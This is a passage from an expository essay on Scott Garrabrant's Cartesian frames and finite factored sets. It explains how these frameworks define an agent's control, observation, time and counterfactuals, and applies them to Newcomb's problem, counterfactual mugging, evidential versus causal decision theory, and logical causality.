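| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

This agent can see the weather. An agent that can't has only the first two rows.

The frame is "Cartesian" because it separates the agent from its environment, as AIXI does. But the same worlds can have many frames, and none is the correct one. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Garrabrant's series, the aim is to derive the agent's inputs, its outputs and time from the table instead of assuming them.

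Let *S* be a set of worlds, such as those in which the agent has an umbrella. The agent can *ensure* *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S*. It *controls* *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S* and another lies entirely outside:

$$\exists a\,\forall e:\ a\cdot e\in S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists a'\,\forall e:\ a'\cdot e\notin S$$

The agent *observes* *S* if it can make its behaviour depend on *S*. This means that for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, it has a single option that gives the same result as *a*₀ whenever that result is in *S*, and the same result as *a*₁ whenever it is not. The agent with four rows observes rain, but the agent with two rows does not, because it cannot combine "carry it" in rain with "leave it" in sun. Both agents control whether they have an umbrella.

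These definitions sometimes depart from ordinary usage. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row gives the same world in that column. The agent then controls nothing, because no row guarantees an umbrella. It also counts as observing the meteor, since its options don't differ there and it can trivially "respond" to the strike in any way.

Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same thing, as long as the environment has at least one option:

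1. Suppose that in some column *a*₀ leads to a world in *S* and *a*₁ leads to a world outside it.
2. If the agent observes *S*, it has an option that copies *a*₁ when *S* holds and *a*₀ when it doesn't.
3. In that column, this option cannot lead to a world in *S*, because it would have to match *a*₁, which leads outside. It cannot lead outside either, because it would have to match *a*₀, which leads inside.
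4. So if the agent observes *S*, every column lies entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it.
5. If the agent controls *S*, it has one row inside *S* and one outside, so every column is mixed. It therefore does not observe *S*.

The impossible option in step 2 resembles the agent that does the opposite of whatever a predictor announces. An agent that can choose any world therefore observes nothing of interest, and an agent with only one option observes everything.

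*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021), a paper for philosophers, uses Newcomb's problem as its first illustration. It can be drawn as a table whose rows are one-boxing and two-boxing and whose columns are a full and an empty opaque box. In this table the agent does not control what is in the box. But a column can also stand for a way the world responds to the agent. With a perfect predictor, the table could have a single column, in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one, and the agent would control the contents. The framework allows both tables, so the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers becomes a dispute about which columns the table should have.

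We can also make a frame coarser by ignoring some differences between worlds, and this can change what the agent observes. Suppose the umbrella agent has to look out of the window to check the weather, and our worlds record whether it looked. Then the agent doesn't observe rain, because no option gives exactly the result of "carry it without looking" in rain and "leave it without looking" in sun. If we stop recording whether it looked, it does observe rain.

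The paper treats commitment as the loss of rows. After a commitment, the agent is a "subagent" of the earlier agent in the same formal sense that a sales department is a subagent of its company.

### Why the frames did not capture time

Each option in a frame covers the agent's whole life, so it is not obvious how a frame can represent an agent that learns something halfway through. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in the series, illustrates the problem with two people who write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Zoe has four options, since she can write 0, write 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef has eight, since he has two choices for the first digit and, for each, four ways of responding to the second.

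Yosef does not observe Zoe's digit in this frame, because the column where she copies his first digit contains worlds with both values of hers. But he can use her digit when he picks the third. To represent this, Garrabrant moves Yosef's first choice into the environment. The new frame has four columns, one for each pair of opening digits, and 16 rows, one for each way of assigning a third digit to the four pairs. Yosef now observes the second digit but no longer controls the first.

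The same step works for longer histories. We group complete histories of the world by whether they agree up to a given moment, with finer groupings for later moments. Garrabrant proves that, over time, what the agent controls can only shrink and what it observes can only grow. He describes time as a ritual in which an agent gives up control of the world in order to condition on it.

In the 2021 paper on factored sets, however, Garrabrant judges that Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. One weakness is that the person who draws the frame, as in the example, has to supply the sequence of groupings and so must already know the order of events. Garrabrant told Filan he was dissatisfied for a more basic reason, which is that a frame assumes we can vary the agent's option and the environment's option independently. He wanted to know what makes that possible, and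 this question led him to orthogonality.

A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. With more factors, the order of events follows from their histories.

### When an agent can take an observation for granted

Section 7.3 of the factored-sets paper defines observation again. Let the partition *A* be the agent's choice, let *W* be everything the agent cares about, and let *E* be an event. Write *X*ₑ for the question of whether *E* happens. The agent observes *E*, with respect to *W*, if

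$$A \perp X_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \perp W \mid \text{not-}E$$

The first condition means that the choice cannot affect whether *E* happens. The second means that if *E* doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. Together they mean that the agent can safely choose as if *E* were true, though they don't imply that it is.

In the umbrella case, let the factors be the weather, what the agent would do in rain, and what it would do in sun. The choice for rain does not affect the weather and makes no difference if the sun is out, so the agent can make that choice by assuming rain. It can likewise make the choice for sun by assuming sun. Garrabrant defines an agent as observing a whole partition when it can be divided into subagents, here the two choices, that each observe one answer.

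Counterfactual mugging can be modeled with only two factors, the coin and the agent's policy of paying or refusing. The agent seems to observe tails. The first condition holds because the coin and the policy are separate factors. The second condition fails because, when the coin lands heads, the agent receives $10,000 if its policy is to pay and nothing otherwise, so the history of its winnings, given heads, contains the policy. The agent therefore cannot safely assume tails.

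In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent seems to observe that the second box is full. But the predictor filled it because of what the agent would do on seeing it full. That choice is in the history of the box's contents, so the first condition fails. Garrabrant gives these two verdicts in the paper. The table adds the umbrella and Parfit's hitchhiker, worked out from the same definition:

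| Choice | Event | Choice can't affect the event | Choice doesn't matter without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella or not, if it rains | Rain | Yes | Yes |
| Pay Omega or refuse | Tails | Yes | No |
| One box or both, on seeing a full box | Full box | No | Yes |
| Pay the driver or refuse | Arriving in town | No | Yes |

The definition explains why ordinary agents can wait for their observations and then forget about the alternatives, and it identifies what goes wrong in each of the puzzles. But it does not show that the agent should pay Omega. Someone who cares only about the branch she is in can choose a *W* that treats all outcomes after heads as the same. Her choice then makes no difference to *W* if the coin lands heads, so both conditions hold, and she can assume tails and keep her $100. The disagreement about whether unreal possibilities matter becomes a disagreement about which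 *W* to choose.

The definition also has an awkward consequence for MacAskill's bomb case. The agent is looking at a bomb, but the predictor put it there because of what the agent would do, so by this definition the agent does not observe it. Critics of functional decision theory would say this is the wrong meaning of "observe". One can answer that the word here covers only facts an agent may take for granted while it chooses, but the dispute is about whether the agent may take the bomb for granted.

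Observation in this sense is also all or nothing. A predictor that is right 50.01% of the time violates the first condition just as a perfect one does, even though the better policy with such a poor predictor is to take both boxes. Garrabrant suggests that an embedded agent might treat orthogonality as a simplifying assumption. An agent that sees a coin land heads could assume that its choice does not affect the worlds where the coin landed tails, even if this is only approximately true.

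### When a counterfactual is well defined

In a factored set, we can change one factor and leave the rest alone. Take two-bit strings again, with the first bit *X* and the second bit *Y* as factors, and suppose the actual string is 01. If the first bit had been 1, the string would have been 11. But supposing that the bits had matched doesn't determine which bit to change, so the string could have been 00 or 11.

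Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if it contains all the information in the factors of its history. Writing ⋁ for the partition that combines several others, the condition is

$$X = \bigvee h(X)$$

The first bit passes this test because its history is just the first bit. The variable for whether the bits match fails because its history contains both bits, which together identify the string, while knowing that they match leaves two strings possible. The result depends on the factorization. If the factors were the first bit and whether the bits match, the second bit would fail instead.

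Few everyday facts would pass such a strict test, so Garrabrant also defines a weaker one. A partition is counterfactable relative to *W* if, once we know the answer to it, the rest of its history tells us nothing more about *W*:

$$\bigvee h(X) \perp W \mid X$$

The rooms with the noisy display illustrate the difference. The average temperature isn't counterfactable, because many lists of temperatures have the same average. Supposing that the average were 20 degrees therefore doesn't determine how warm the kitchen would be. But the average is counterfactable relative to the display, because the display depends only on the average and its own error. The same supposition determines what the display would show, up to that error.

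Some counterfactual questions seem clear and others hopeless. On Garrabrant's account, the hopeless ones describe the imagined change in too little detail to determine its effects.

### Newcomb's problem as a factored set

*Saving Time* put forward the hope that loops would disappear once coarse and refined descriptions could have different places in time. The following test derives the histories in Newcomb's problem from Garrabrant's definitions, though the example is not his. Let there be three factors:

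- the choice, which is to take one box or both;
- the details of the act, such as which hand the agent uses; and
- the predictor's noise, which determines whether it makes a mistake.

| Question | History if the predictor is perfect | History if it can err |
|---|---|---|
| One box or both? | choice | choice |
| Is the opaque box full? | choice | choice, noise |
| What exactly does the agent do? | choice, details | choice, details |

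With a perfect predictor, the noise has no effect. The history of the box's contents is strictly contained in the history of the fully described act, so the contents come strictly before the act. The box is full exactly when the agent takes one box, so the coarse choice and the contents are the same partition and have the same history.

If the predictor can err, only the contents depend on the noise, and only the full act depends on the details. Neither history contains the other, so the contents are neither before nor after the full act. The coarse choice is strictly before both. In either case there is no loop, and the coarse choice comes early enough to affect the box.

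A critic could object that this result depends on making the choice a factor. A causal decision theorist would instead use as factors the agent's predisposition, which the predictor reads without error, and the agent's response, which determines whether it follows that predisposition. The history of the contents is then just the predisposition, while the history of the choice includes both factors, so the contents come strictly before the choice.

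In principle, the method for ordering two bits could use data to decide between the two models. Suppose 70% of agents take one box, and the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Whether the prediction is correct is then independent of the agent's choice but depends on the contents, since the prediction is correct for about 99.6% of full boxes and only 97.7% of empty ones. This implies that the choice comes strictly before the contents. If the prediction were instead correct for 99% of full boxes and 99% of empty ones, the same argument would imply that the contents come first. As with a fair coin, the method gives no answer if exactly half the agents take one box.

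By this test, the usual statement of the problem favours one-boxers, since the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of agent. But authors use a single accuracy figure for convenience. A real predictor's error rates for the two kinds would rarely match exactly, and we could infer nothing if they differed.

More generally, no factored set can contain a loop, because two histories cannot each be strictly contained in the other. Garrabrant does not prove that every apparent loop has a factored set that represents it faithfully. He says only that the framework "possibly" provides the tools. Some descriptions have no such factored set. The one with the contrary agent is an example, because no possibility contains both that agent and a correct announcement of its act. If the agent instead does whatever the predictor announces, there are two possibilities, and a factored set can represent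 both but doesn't determine which one happens.

The definitions also limit the proposal's use in ordinary planning, where the coarse, earlier description is supposed to be the agent's model of the effects. Suppose the gardener's memory alone determines whether she waters her seedlings, and the crop fails if she forgets. Her memory is then in the history of the crop's success, so the crop's success is not strictly before the watering. A coarse fact about the outcome can come strictly before a decision only if no further factor in the decision could change it. Her expectation of a good crop still comes before the watering, but it is not a coarse description of the crop if she might forget.

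### Order from a particular standpoint

Garrabrant also defines time given an event *E*. *X* is before *Y* given *E* if the history of *X* given *E* is strictly contained in the history of *Y* given *E*. He isn't sure this has any important philosophical meaning, but he thinks it may help where time seems to flow in several directions, and so may flatten some loops.

In Newcomb's problem, seeing what is in the box can reverse the order of the choice and the contents. In the first model, where the predictor can err, the choice is strictly before the contents until someone looks in the box. Once someone has seen that the box is full, the contents are settled and have an empty history. The choice now has a larger history, because a full box means either that the agent takes one box and the predictor was right, or that it takes both and the predictor was wrong. This ties the choice to the noise,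 and the contents now come strictly before the choice.

This reproduces the conflict between the logical and the physical order, but for a fairly trivial reason, since anything we already know comes first in this sense. The definition of observation is more useful. By that definition, the agent is not entitled to reason from the fact that the box is full, because its choice can affect whether the box is full.

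Garrabrant told Filan that he had a "vague hope" of defining agents as things whose own order of events tends to disagree with other orders, such as the physical one. If agency is time travel, and factored sets remove the time travel, he needs another account of what makes something an agent.

### From counterfactuals to a decision rule

These definitions describe what an agent can take for granted and what it can meaningfully suppose, but not which act it should choose. In a November 2022 post that he warned was speculative, Garrabrant partly filled this gap by showing how both standard decision theories fit into the framework.

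He suggests that an agent often asks about an act in too little detail. Before it can evaluate the act, the agent has to add details until the question is counterfactable, using only facts that come no later than the act. Evidential and causal decision theory differ in which details the agent adds.

In the causal decision theorist's model of Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose half of all agents are predisposed to take one box and half to take both. In 98% of cases the agent follows its predisposition, in 1% it takes one box regardless, and in 1% it takes both regardless. The predictor is then right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. "The agent takes both boxes" is not counterfactable relative to the money, because the agent could take both with either predisposition, and the predisposition determines what is in the box.

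CDT fills in only the response, so that the agent takes both boxes whatever its predisposition. It leaves the predisposition alone, so the opaque box is still full with probability 1/2. EDT fills in both the predisposition and the response, drawing them at random from the combinations that lead to two-boxing, in proportion to their probabilities. In 99% of these draws the agent was predisposed to take both boxes, so the opaque box is empty with probability 0.99.

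If each act is already counterfactable relative to what the agent cares about, no details are missing, and Garrabrant shows that the two theories recommend the same act. His agents choose without having observed anything, so the result applies to updateless versions of the theories. The first model of Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the choice is itself a factor, so both theories recommend taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough.

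Garrabrant thinks that both theories generally add the wrong details. When he plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks like him, his opponent shares some of his reasoning but not all of it. Supposing that he defects should change the shared part to some extent, but he has no formula for how much. He believes the answer depends on how the agent's reasoning works. This makes the disagreement between the theories more precise, but it leaves the hardest step to judgement, just as functional decision theory leaves the drawing of its graph to judgement.

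Another difficulty is that the history of any real event is enormous. A snowstorm depends on the previous day's weather over a wide area, and if we hold that weather fixed, we can't coherently suppose that the storm didn't happen. Garrabrant proposes holding fixed only what happened before some suitable point, describing the world coarsely, and treating counterfactability as a matter of degree.

### Causality among logical facts

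Factored sets have trouble with the original puzzles about self-prediction, because those puzzles involve programs whose behaviour is fixed by logic. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent program returns 5 in every genuine possibility, so the question "which note does it take?" has only one answer and an empty history. The framework therefore places the question before every other and makes it independent of them all, which doesn't help the agent work out what would happen if it took the $10.

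To say more, we would have to include possibilities that are logically impossible. Garrabrant noticed the same problem with Cartesian frames. In a comment on the last post of his series on them, he called connecting the frames with logical uncertainty a major open problem, because they assume a set of possible worlds that includes unrealised ones.

A logical inductor might provide a starting point for inferring logical causality, because it assigns probabilities to answers that are in fact impossible. Garrabrant first considered applying Pearl's methods to those probabilities. He now thinks this would have failed, because too many logical facts determine one another. He considers factored sets much closer to what is needed, but "still far from ready".

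The main obstacle he names is the coincidence that arose with two fair coins. Suppose one program computes whether the trillionth digit of π is odd, another does the same for the next digit, and a third runs both and reports whether their answers match. The third program depends on the first two. But all three answers look alike to an inductor that has not yet worked out the digits, and its probabilities don't show that the third program comes later.

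The symmetries that Garrabrant has suggested adding to factored sets might help here. The test for coincidences that follows from Garrabrant and colleagues' later theorem requires shifting the probabilities slightly, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a digit of π, which nobody can change.
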